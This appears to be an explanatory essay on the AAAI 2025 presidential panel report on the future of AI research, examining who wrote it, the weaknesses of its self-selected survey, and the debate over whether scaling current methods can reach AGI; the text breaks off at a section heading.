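# The AAAI 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research

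## What is the report, who wrote it and how was it made?

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* is a report on the state and direction of AI research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scholarly society, published it in March 2025. A panel of 25 researchers wrote its 17 short chapters with help from 15 others, and 475 people answered a survey on the same topics. The report became known for one survey result, which The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most mental work.

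### The society and its panels

The AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It is a nonprofit that runs conferences and symposia, publishes a quarterly magazine and awards grants. Its stated goals include improving public understanding of AI and guiding the people who plan and fund research, both of which are directly relevant to the report.

The AAAI's main conference is among the largest in the field. According to the 2026 proceedings, authors submitted nearly 29,000 papers to the main track of the January 2026 meeting in Singapore, about 20,000 of them from China. The subjects range from computer vision to planning, robotics and logic, so the society uses "AI" to mean much more than the chatbots most people now associate with the word.

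A presidential panel is a study that the AAAI's president commissions. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired an earlier one in 2008 and 2009, on the long-term effects of AI on society. Both also sat on the 2025 panel, as did five other members of the earlier one: Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Alan Mackworth, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe.

A panel like this produces expert opinion. According to a disclaimer before the list of members, the findings "do not represent the opinion of their institutions or companies", so Horvitz's name on the report doesn't mean that Microsoft endorses it. The disclaimer does not mention the AAAI, which published the report under its own name and still features the panel on its home page, alongside the Fall 2026 issue of its magazine.

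### Who wrote it

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM Research and AAAI president from 2022 to 2025, led the work. She writes in her introduction that she chose 24 researchers, and the printed list has 25 names because it includes hers. Sources therefore differ on the size of the panel. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, a news item for the site AIhub, gives 24 members with Rossi as chair, while Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, the page for a webinar series on the report, gives 25.

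Most of them are senior academics, and 20 of the 25 list only a university. Of the other five, Rossi is at IBM, Horvitz is at Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano is at Sony. Stone divides his time between the University of Texas at Austin and Sony, and Karen Myers works at SRI International, a research institute. The 15 additional contributors, who each helped with one chapter, include a larger share of people from industry, with two from Google, two from Microsoft and one from the chip maker NVIDIA.

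Nobody on either list gives an affiliation with OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies whose models set off the changes the panel was trying to describe. The panel acknowledges in its chapter on ethics and safety that academia does not develop the leading models, because of their scale and cost. Most members were therefore judging the technology from outside the laboratories that make it, presumably without seeing unreleased systems. The panel points out in the same chapter that academics also have an advantage, because they owe no duty to shareholders.

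Several members are also known for work in branches of AI much older than today's chatbots. Eugene Freuder and Christian Bessiere work on constraint solving, Subbarao Kambhampati on automated planning and Michael Wooldridge on systems of interacting agents. A panel of engineers who train large models would probably have chosen different topics.

A few contributors come up repeatedly in the debate over the report. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. The contributors to the chapter on AGI were Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at Mila in Montreal; Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell; and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the chapter on hype, *AI Perception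 vs. Reality*.

### How they worked

The work ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Meredith Ellison, the AAAI's executive director, told Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that she and Rossi first discussed possible topics and members, and that the group then decided on the main areas and brought in more experts. The whole panel held monthly calls, and each chapter's team held extra ones. The members met in person for one full day in January 2025. The AAAI office prepared and sent out the survey.

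Rossi announced the report at the society's 2025 conference in Philadelphia, as her term ended. On 1 March, Kambhampati posted that the report was out and that the panel would discuss it at the conference that day (AIhub, 2025). Webinars on individual topics followed. In May 2026, Ellison said the report was "not finished" and that the AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months.

The report's judgements about "current" AI refer to systems from about the winter of 2024–25. Virginia Dignum and Wooldridge, who chaired the chapter on agents, mention that they are writing in late 2024. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, cites results from December 2024, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. (Kautz credits the test to Google, but OpenAI made it.) The newest model in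 the reference list on reasoning is one that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

### What it is for

Rossi writes that the report aims "to clearly identify the trajectory of AI research in a structured way". Her introduction mostly lists the pressures that make this hard. Researchers are moving to companies because companies own the hardware. Papers appear faster than reviewers can check them, and many scientists now release work without any review. The press and social media carry contradictory accounts of what AI can do, while countries and companies compete to lead. She wanted the report to describe current trends and the problems researchers still have to solve before people can rely on AI where the stakes are high.

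She hoped the report would be useful to the whole research community, but also had the panel write it in non-technical language for policymakers, funding agencies, the media, experts in other disciplines and the general public. Ellison explained the timing a little more bluntly, saying that AI was a hot topic in the media again and the moment seemed right to point out how much research remained to be done. That may well be true, but it is also what one would expect a society of researchers to tell the people who fund research, which is worth keeping in mind when a chapter ends by calling for more research.

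### The seventeen chapters

The printed order is not random, and the chapters fall into rough groups:

- what AI systems can do and whether people can trust them: reasoning, factuality and trustworthiness, agents, evaluation, ethics and safety, and embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body)
- neighbouring fields: cognitive science, and hardware
- uses: social good, sustainability, and scientific discovery
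- where the field is heading and how outsiders see it: AGI, perception versus reality, and the diversity of research approaches
- who does the research, and where: research beyond the AI community, the role of academia, and geopolitics

Most chapters are four pages long, including references. The chapter on AGI is six pages and the one on sustainability is seven, so none is a full survey of its subject.

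Each chapter has the same five parts: main takeaways, context and history, current state and trends, research challenges, and community opinion. The chapter on reasoning, which Bessiere chaired with Holger Hoos and Kambhampati, is typical. It opens with three takeaways, the last of which is that large models have become impressive at reasoning but nobody can yet guarantee their reasoning is correct. The history runs from the 13th-century philosopher Ramon Lull, who tried to mechanise logic, to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program of 1956. The section on the current state contrasts the new models with older methods that offer guarantees. The research challenges are mostly open questions, including whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond current methods.

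The fifth part, community opinion, summarises the survey answers on the topic, and the chairs often add their own views. For example, only 37.4% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chairs conclude that the field should do more to explain the importance of formal methods, but someone else could conclude that most researchers have moved on from them. The percentages and the chairs' commentary appear in the same paragraphs, so it helps to distinguish between them.

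### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable weights. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Kautz describes an LLM's memory as reconstructive, meaning that the model rebuilds each answer from information spread across its weights instead of looking it up in stored documents. This is why an LLM can produce fluent but false statements. One common remedy is to have the system fetch relevant documents first and answer from those, although the answer then depends on the quality of the documents.

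Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical relations instead of patterns that a neural network has learned. A typical product is the SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long logical formula. Engineers use such solvers to verify computer chips. The conclusions of symbolic reasoning are certain if the premises are right, whereas an LLM's reasoning is at best plausible. Neuro-symbolic AI tries to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. In an example from Kautz, which Amazon's cloud business already supports, people write rules that answers must obey, a language model proposes answers, and a checker rejects those that break the rules.

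Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models, without a new method. The case for it is that performance rises predictably as resources grow, a pattern researchers have measured many times. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) quote a strong version of this claim from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that every tenfold increase in resources produces the same gain in intelligence. Going from 10 units to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many extra units. The formula can encourage optimists because it sets no upper limit on intelligence, but the growing expense can worry those who fund the work.

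AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. A workable definition is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, require human level or better across *any* task, and add that academics don't agree on what would qualify. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper from the month before the panel's report, gives examples of other people's definitions but deliberately offers none of its own. Rossi said in IBM's *Beyond big models*, "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI."

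Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Conitzer and Russell mention one current technique, in which developers steer a model's behaviour with principles written in plain English, such as that it should prefer the response closest to what a peaceful and wise person might say. They write that most researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, and they call today's methods "extremely brittle". In the chapter on evaluation, which Myers chaired, "alignment" has a narrower meaning, which is a user's ability to direct a system and adjust it to the task. People debating the risks of advanced AI nearly always use the broader sense.

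### A companion report

The paper by Jensen and colleagues appeared in July 2025 and comes from the Computing Community Consortium, which receives funding from the US National Science Foundation, according to USC Viterbi's *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*. Yolanda Gil and Selman, both members of the AAAI panel, had earlier chaired a research roadmap for the consortium. For the 2025 paper, the consortium's task force held roundtables with AAAI Fellows during and shortly after the Philadelphia conference. At one, Rossi described the consortium's project and the AAAI panel's as complementary.

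The AAAI panel reviewed the current state of 17 topics, while Jensen and colleagues asked what might replace the current paradigm of deep neural networks and very large models. They looked for candidates that were possible, though not necessarily likely, and that had a credible method as well as a goal. Their six candidates are neuro-symbolic AI, neuromorphic AI (hardware that imitates neurons), embodied AI, multi-agent AI, human-centred AI and quantum AI. They wrote partly to correct a belief they feared was spreading among the public and some policymakers, that "AI is done, except for the scaling".

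## Who answered the survey, and how much weight can its percentages bear?

Of the 475 people who answered the survey, 67% (about 318) were in academia and 19% (about 90) in corporate research, according to Rossi's introduction to the AAAI report. About 20% were students. By region, 53% of respondents came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe, which leaves roughly 38 people from the rest of the world. The vast majority listed AI as one of their main fields, and some also mentioned subjects such as neuroscience, medicine and philosophy.

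The survey's regional split is very different from that of the papers submitted to AAAI's own conference. Around 70% of submissions for the 2026 meeting came from China, while all of Asia accounts for only a fifth of the survey. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts papers and the other people, and the meeting was a year later and in Singapore. But the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

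Of the respondents who answered the questions on evaluation, 90% spend more than a tenth of their working time on it, which suggests that most of them do research themselves. Among those who answered the questions on agents, only 29% named LLMs as a technique they use, though no other technique was more common. A poll of staff at OpenAI or Google would presumably have found a much higher share. Rossi does not say how many of the roughly 90 corporate researchers work for companies that build the leading models.

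### Dates, invitations and response rate

The AAAI does not appear to have published the survey's dates, the text of the invitation, the number of people invited or the full questionnaire. None of these are in Rossi's introduction, Smith's announcement of the report or Ellison's interview with Association Adviser. The survey must have run between summer 2024 and the report's release in March 2025.

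It would be useful to know exactly when respondents answered the survey, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, became prominent during those months. OpenAI previewed its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one in January 2025. Someone who answered a question about "current approaches" in the summer of 2024 may have had quite different systems in mind from someone who answered it in early 2025.

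It is also unclear whom the AAAI asked. Rossi writes that she wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community". Jensen and colleagues describe the respondents as members of the AAAI, and Smith calls them AI researchers. These are different groups, since the "community" could include anyone who has ever submitted a paper to the conference, not only the AAAI's members.

AAAI's membership allows a rough estimate of the response rate. The society's *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), a statement to the US government from the same month as the report, puts membership at over 8,000. If the office invited all of them and only members replied, the response rate was about 6% at most. This is an inference, and the real figure could be higher if the office invited only some members, or lower if it also invited people outside the society. Other surveys of experts give more detail. *Towards Best Practices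 in AGI Safety and Governance* reports 51 responses from 92 people invited, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research methodologies* gives exact dates and the kinds of people invited.

A low response rate makes a result wrong only if the people who reply differ, on the question at hand, from the people who don't. Suppose that all 475 respondents had answered the question on scaling, that 76% of them doubted it would lead to AGI, and that the other 7,500 or so members were evenly divided. About 52% of all members would then be doubters. If the other members thought like the respondents, the figure would be 76%. The published information isn't enough to tell which of these cases is right.

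The bias could run in either direction. People who have spent their careers on planning or logic may feel that the field has neglected them, which would give them a good reason to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. People who expect AGI soon could be just as eager to say so. Researchers at the leading companies may have had less time or freedom to answer.

### People chose which chapters to answer

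Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on hype, and 31%, or about 147 people, on embodied AI. So most of the percentages in the report describe only part of the sample, and that part differs from chapter to chapter.

Two chairs, Alan Mackworth in the chapter on embodied AI and Brooks in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, warn in the same words that the respondents to their theme "are self-selected" and that readers must keep the bias in mind. Mackworth then calls it significant that about three-quarters of his respondents find embodied AI relevant to their research. The figure is 74%, including the 27% who called the topic only "somewhat relevant", and it amounts to about 23% of all 475 respondents. Those who skipped the questions include the others who might have called the topic relevant, as well as everyone who never works with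 robots and had no reason to look at them.

The other chapters show the same pattern. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own work. The figure was over 75% for factuality and trustworthiness, and 67.5% for ethics and safety. One would expect high figures when people pick the topics they work on, and these are weak evidence of how many AI researchers in general care about each topic.

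Kautz, another chapter chair, is less careful than Mackworth and Brooks. He attributes his chapter's results to "the AAAI community" without saying how many people answered. The line under the chapter's title reads that "most scientists are pessimistic" about solving factuality and trustworthiness in the near future. The chapter's only relevant survey result is that around 60% of respondents disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. Most scientists may well be pessimistic, but 60% of an unstated share of a self-selected sample is weak evidence of that.

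The accounts that made the AGI result famous don't say how many people answered the AGI questions either. Teun van der Weij quotes the 76% in a forum post beside the total of 475 respondents, without a separate count for AGI, so a reader would naturally assume that all 475 had answered. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* avoids this omission by immediately reporting that 231 of 328 respondents took the AGI questions.

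### Recovering the hidden sample sizes

The chairs of two chapters give percentages to two decimal places, which is precise enough to work out how many people answered. Only certain group sizes can produce a given percentage, because the number of people who chose an answer must be whole. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58.75% of respondents named privacy as a pressing concern. That is exactly 94 people out of 160, but it would be 93.4 out of 159.

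One match proves little, since several group sizes can produce any single percentage. Several matches together are much stronger evidence:

| Chapter | Answer | Percentage printed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety | Privacy is a pressing concern | 58.75% | 94 of 160 |
| Ethics and safety | Responsibility is a pressing concern | 49.38% | 79 of 160 |
| Ethics and safety | Technical research is a key strategy | 71.88% | 115 of 160 |
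| Ethics and safety | Joint conferences would help | 76.25% | 122 of 160 |
| Agents | Uses LLMs | 29.34% | 49 of 167 |
| Agents | LLM agents could help in collaborative problem-solving | 68.86% | 115 of 167 |
| Agents | LLMs' general knowledge is a poor fit for specific systems | 59.88% | 100 of 167 |

The only group sizes up to 475 that fit the four ethics percentages in the table are 160 and 320. A group of 320 is very unlikely, because ten percentages in that chapter fit 160, so the ten counts out of 320 would all have to be even. The chance of that is about one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, 167 is more likely than 334 for the chapter on agents.

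Some percentages don't fit a chapter's full number of respondents. In the ethics chapter, 57.86% said that research on AI ethics lacks resources. No whole number of people out of 160 gives that percentage, but 92 out of 159 does, so one person apparently skipped the question. In the chapter on agents, 42.33% fits 69 people out of 163, so four people seem to have skipped that question.

All of this is inference, and neither 160 nor 167 appears in the chapters. The method can be checked against the chapter on reasoning, which gives the share who answered as "slightly over 55%". The percentages in that chapter are less useful because they have only one decimal place, but most of them fit a group of 262, which is 55.2% of 475.

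If the numbers are right, about 34% of respondents answered the questions on ethics and safety and 35% answered those on agents, close to the shares for hype and embodied AI. About a third seems to have been the normal share for a topic, with reasoning as the exception. Reasoning is the first topic in the report, and if it also came first in the questionnaire, some people may have lost patience and stopped answering after it.

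The decimals in these percentages mean little, because each person in a group of 160 accounts for more than half a percentage point. One more person worried about privacy would have raised the figure from 58.75% to 59.38%.

The method doesn't work on the AGI result because The Decoder and van der Weij quote it as a whole number, 76%, and any group of 100 or more people can produce a result that rounds to 76%.

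### The margin of error, and what it leaves out

Pollsters usually attach a margin of error to a percentage. The standard 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who answered. If one drew many random samples from the same population, about 95% of them would give a result within this distance of the true figure.

If all 475 people answered a question, a result of 76% has a margin of error of 3.8 points, for a range of roughly 72% to 80%. If only 160 answered, as seems to have happened for ethics and safety, the margin is 6.6 points and the range is about 69% to 83%. For the 147 or so people who answered on embodied AI, the margin would be 6.9 points. The margin grows slowly as the sample shrinks because it depends on the square root of the sample size, so losing two-thirds of the sample less than doubles it.

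By this calculation, a clear majority doubts scaling in every case, but the formula assumes that chance alone determined who answered. Here people decided for themselves, first whether to take the survey and then whether to answer on a given topic. A margin of error covers only the error from random sampling, so it doesn't show how much these choices may have skewed the result.

Self-selection could distort the result much more than sampling error. Suppose that 160 of the 475 respondents answered the AGI question and that 76% of them, or about 122, doubted scaling. If the 315 who skipped it were evenly divided, the share of doubters among all respondents would be 59%, well outside the margin of error of 69% to 83%. If none of the 315 doubted scaling, the share would be 26%, and if all of them did, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is believable, but the true share can't be calculated from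 the 160 answers. Surveying ten times as many people, self-selected in the same way, would shrink the margin to about two points but wouldn't reduce the bias.

### Slips and leading questions

The reporting is careless in one place. In the copy of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* hosted by the blog Language Log, 59% of respondents favour a community-run repository of predictions about AI, but the breakdown is 40% who agree and 29% who strongly agree, which makes 69%. One of the three numbers must be wrong, and there is no way to tell which. The other totals in the chapter add up. This copy may be an earlier version, since its page numbers differ from those in the report's table of contents.

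The chapter on agents has a stranger case. Dignum and Wooldridge describe a debate over whether to build systems of several LLM agents, and they contrast the 51.5% who call such systems essential for sustainable AI with the 42.33% who disagree that they add unnecessary complexity. Both groups favour the systems. The chapter omits the share who think the systems are needlessly complex, which a reader would need to judge the debate.

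The wording of the questions may also have affected the percentages. One question on hype was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which presupposes that the perception of AI doesn't match the reality and that the mismatch does harm. In the question just before it, 79% disagreed that perception matches reality, yet 90% then picked a way in which the mismatch was hindering research. Unless the others skipped the second question, some of them picked an effect of a mismatch they had not said existed. Many of the other questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce more agreement than a neutral choice between two views. Without the full questionnaire, it is hard to know how much the wording affected the other results.

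### What the percentages can support

The survey shows what several hundred engaged people in and around the AAAI thought, most of them academics and most with first-hand knowledge of AI. It can also support comparisons within a chapter, because the same people answered each question. In the ethics chapter, for example, about 122 people thought joint conferences would help the ethics and safety camps work together, and 103 chose multidisciplinary education. Self-selection could distort both numbers, but it is less likely to have reversed their order.

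Ellison told Association Adviser that the aim was to include as much of the community as possible, "not just the smaller cadre of experts", and in that sense the survey was more of a consultation than a poll. Some of its most useful material doesn't depend on percentages. For example, respondents to Kautz's chapter pointed out that it is wrong to call a system trustworthy without saying for what purpose, and the merit of that suggestion doesn't depend on who made it.

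The survey's results can't be generalized to the whole field. Fortune (2025) took the result on scaling as a sign that "a majority of academics in the field" agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that larger language models alone would not reach human level. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* credited the view to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which merges the 25 people who wrote the report with the 475 who answered the questions. Most AI academics may agree with LeCun, but showing that would require a random sample of them, or at least a comparison between the people who answered the survey and those who did not.

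The 76% is the share of respondents who chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that scaling will fail to produce AGI. Someone who put the chance of scaling producing AGI at 40% could reasonably have chosen "unlikely", and so could someone who put it at 10%. The figure would have been the same even if everyone in the 76% had put the chance at 40%.

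## What does the report say about AGI, and why did most respondents doubt that scaling would reach it?

The report's chapter on AGI (pages 61 to 66) deals with a goal that, according to The Decoder, still has no formal definition and no agreed tests. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes AGI as machines that learn as effectively as people or better, whereas other definitions mention only performance. A system that did most mental work as well as people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read, would meet the performance definitions but not the one based on learning. Bengio, who contributed to the chapter, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper that proposes a measurable standard based on human cognition.

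Researchers have wanted both narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks, and general AI, which would have the flexibility of human intelligence, since the field began, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* from AI100, a long-running Stanford study. They have also long misjudged how soon general AI would arrive. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

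The panel nevertheless thinks the goal of AGI has been useful, even if nobody ever builds it. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes the chapter as saying that AGI's "aspirational goals" have "inspired many fundamental advances in AI". The panel also values progress in single fields. Its example, The Decoder reports, is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has sped up biology without being general. Faster science is one of the main benefits the panel would expect from AGI, so AlphaFold shows that some of those benefits can come before AGI does.

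### The missing abilities

The Decoder lists five weaknesses that the panel saw in early 2025 systems: long-term planning, continual learning, structured episodic memory, causal reasoning, and dealing with the physical world. TechFinitive adds generalising beyond the training data. Neither article repeats any examples from the chapter.

Planning a long project is hard even when each step is easy, because mistakes accumulate. Someone renovating a house has to book the plumber before the plasterer, keep to a budget for months and redo the schedule when the tiles arrive late. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A model can therefore look competent in a short test and still be useless for a long project. But people who believe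 in scaling also have some reason for optimism, since a small gain in reliability can make much longer projects feasible.

Continual learning means learning on the job. A new bookkeeper who finds out in her first week that one client always pays late will still know it a month later. The models of 2025 could not update their own weights after release, so a correction in one conversation did not change the model itself. The essay *Continual Learning* describes the usual workaround, which is to put relevant notes in the model's prompt. This fails when the notes exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, as happens to programmers with a large body of code.

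Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including what happened, where and when. The essay's example is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Even with extensive knowledge of ferns, such a robot might overwater one. A simple log would help, but the robot would also have to find the right entry at the right moment and recognise that the log is out of date if someone else has watered the plants. This is presumably why the panel asks for memory with structure.

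To see the difficulty with causal reasoning, suppose a hospital's records show that patients on a strong drug die more often than patients on a weak one. The strong drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest people. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions about what would happen if a doctor switched a patient to the other drug. An experiment could show which is right. In the report's chapter on embodied AI, Mackworth writes that agents that only observe the world "typically learn correlational models", while agents that act in it can test and revise causal ones. He adds that a body is sufficient for this but "not strictly necessary" (AAAI). Language models can also repeat findings from other people's experiments, so their weakness is mainly in working out causes that nobody has yet written down.

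A well-known test of a machine's ability in the physical world is whether it can enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, guess which cupboard holds the mugs and work an unfamiliar coffee maker. Mackworth argues that text omits much of the knowledge this requires, because writers assume their readers already have it. He is still optimistic, and sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that perform at human level.

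Failures to generalise are easiest to see in images and video. Image generators have drawn hands with six fingers, and video generators have struggled to make a ball bounce properly, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025. Some researchers blame a lack of data or computing power. Others think that neural networks are fundamentally unable to generalise knowledge and reason logically. The survey's question on scaling was about this disagreement over whether bigger models would fix such failures.

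### What the 76% were asked

On page 66, the panel reports that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. These quoted phrases presumably come from the questionnaire. The panel adds that the answers suggest doubts about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient" for general intelligence.

The printed result gives neither a date nor a definition of AGI. Respondents who thought scaling was unlikely to reach AGI by 2030 could have ticked the same box as those who held the much stronger view that it was unlikely ever to do so. Unless the questionnaire supplied a definition, a respondent who had the coffee test in mind was also judging scaling against a harder test than one who was thinking of office work.

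The vaguest part of the question is "current AI approaches", which covers more than LLMs but has no stated limits. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments, gives one possible definition: techniques that people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas". Some cases are unclear even under this definition. A model that learns by trial and error to reason at length before answering could count as a scaled-up LLM or as something new, and so could an LLM that solves a problem by writing and running a computer program. Respondents had to decide such cases for themselves, and those who interpreted the phrase narrowly had more reason to answer "unlikely".

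Respondents were also not asked to give reasons for their answer. The best-known reasons come from Russell and Rossi, who co-wrote the report and explained their own doubts to reporters. Many of the 76% may have had different reasons.

### Russell's argument about circuits

Russell told Live Science that today's systems share a basic flaw, because "they all involve training large feedforward circuits". In a feedforward circuit, information passes in one direction through a fixed number of layers. He argues that these circuits have to be enormous to represent many concepts even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps.

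As a toy example, suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A program of a few lines can do this for a string of any length by going through the digits and flipping a switch at each 1. A circuit can't loop, so an engineer has to build it for a particular length. The crudest design lists every string for which the answer is "odd". There are 2^(n−1) such strings of n digits, which is 4 for three digits but 524,288 for twenty. A learner that fills in this list from examples needs a huge number of them and has no basis for classifying the strings it never saw.

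The toy problem also shows a weakness in the argument. A deeper circuit can combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 19 small components for twenty digits. So circuits don't have to be enormous if their layers suit the problem. Whether training produces this compact arrangement or something closer to the list is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between concepts.

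The argument is also harder to apply to LLMs because an LLM is a feedforward circuit only while it produces a single word, or piece of a word. It then adds that output to its input and runs again. A model that writes out its working can therefore imitate a loop, for instance by keeping a count of the ones. Reasoning models rely on this, and Live Science notes that they have given more accurate answers than their predecessors. Russell's objection applies fully to each pass through the network, but it is weaker against a model that can make thousands of passes.

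His claim about data has better support. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher with a recent doctorate from MIT, built a system that answers questions about scenes of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out how they relate. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With only 7,000 examples, it still reaches 92%. The task is narrow and its rules are easy to write down, so the reduction in data would probably be smaller on messier problems.

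As evidence, Russell says that "ordinary human players can easily beat the 'superhuman' Go programs". He was presumably thinking of an attack that researchers developed in 2022 and 2023 on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then to surround and capture the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Amateurs could learn the same method and beat KataGo with it.

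This is good evidence that a system can play far better than any human without reliably understanding something as basic as when a group of stones is in trouble. The words "ordinary" and "easily" overstate the result a little, though, because a machine had to find the trick first, and an amateur who didn't know it would lose badly.

The Go programs are also a strange example against pure circuits, because they aren't pure circuits. In AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a grandmaster, a neural network picks out promising moves and a search procedure explores the tree of positions that follow. Scientific American classes this as a combination of neural and symbolic AI, and KataGo works in much the same way. So the gap that Russell points to occurred in a hybrid of the general kind that many critics of scaling recommend. This suggests that adding a symbolic part doesn't guarantee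 against gaps when the program still relies on a network to judge positions, though it doesn't answer the objection to pure circuits.

Live Science mentions probabilistic programming as one alternative, in which a researcher writes a model of the world as a program that includes elements of chance. Because a program can loop, it can express the odd-number rule in a few lines, and many other concepts just as compactly. Getting a machine to discover good programs by itself is hard because the number of possible programs is enormous and most of them are useless.

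Separately from his argument about circuits, Russell claims that scaling has already stopped producing large gains. He told *New Scientist*, in remarks that TechFinitive quotes, that it had become obvious about a year earlier that the benefits of conventional scaling "had plateaued". He told Live Science that the gains had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. The argument about circuits could be right even if scaling kept producing large gains for years, and a plateau would not prove it, because the gains could have stopped for some other reason, such as a shortage of data.

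### Rossi and the symbolic share

Rossi's doubts are about reasoning. In an interview with IBM, her employer, she said that some models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level yet failed "at simple arithmetic that any elementary school student could handle". She takes this as a sign that networks pick up statistical patterns without understanding the concepts behind them.

Rossi proposes giving AI an explicit structure for reasoning. IBM has a research project on this, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Much like Kautz's example, it uses a language model for the fast part and a symbolic checker for the slow part. Scientific American describes IBM, Rossi's employer, as a backer of such hybrids as a path to AGI, so the company has a stake in her being right, much as OpenAI has a stake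 in scaling.

The inconsistency she describes was real, but it doesn't show that the fix has to be built into the model. A person who is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. The Program-Aided Language model, another system that Scientific American describes, has an LLM translate a problem into Python code, runs the code, and has the LLM explain the result in ordinary language. Someone at OpenAI could fairly call this an LLM with a tool, and Rossi could just as fairly call it a hybrid, since Python is symbolic.

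Hybrids can also fail when the neural network passes a question to the symbolic system. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested this with Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, a decades-long project that encodes common sense as logical rules. They asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into Cyc's formal language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first and amazed the Cyc team, but it contained crucial errors, such as stating that the date had touched the blue object. A symbolic checker can only reason about the statements it receives, so if the network mistranslates the question, the checker will give a wrong answer even if it makes no logical mistakes.

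Most respondents to the questions on reasoning seem to share Rossi's general view. The questionnaire asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques is needed to reach human-level reasoning. According to the AAAI chapter on reasoning, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, and the rest put it at 25% or below. The chapter also reports that 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important (6 or 7 out of 7).

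The 61.8% is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how respondents were meant to measure the symbolic share. In AlphaGo, that share could refer to lines of code, computing time or contribution to winning, which would each give a different number. The answers suggest that people were guessing. Since 61.8% and 38.2% add up to 100%, nobody chose a figure between 25% and 50%, so the questionnaire probably offered a few fixed options. If so, about 37% of respondents, the largest identifiable group at the upper end, chose 50%, which people with no firm opinion also tend to choose.

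But only 23.7% of the same group thought that a process has to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The two answers are compatible, since one can believe that informal reasoning is real reasoning and that reaching human level takes something more rigorous. Still, they don't suggest that the community wants to go back to pure logic. Respondents who chose 25% also wanted a hybrid, so the share who wanted some symbolic component could be well above 61.8%.

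### The 84% figure

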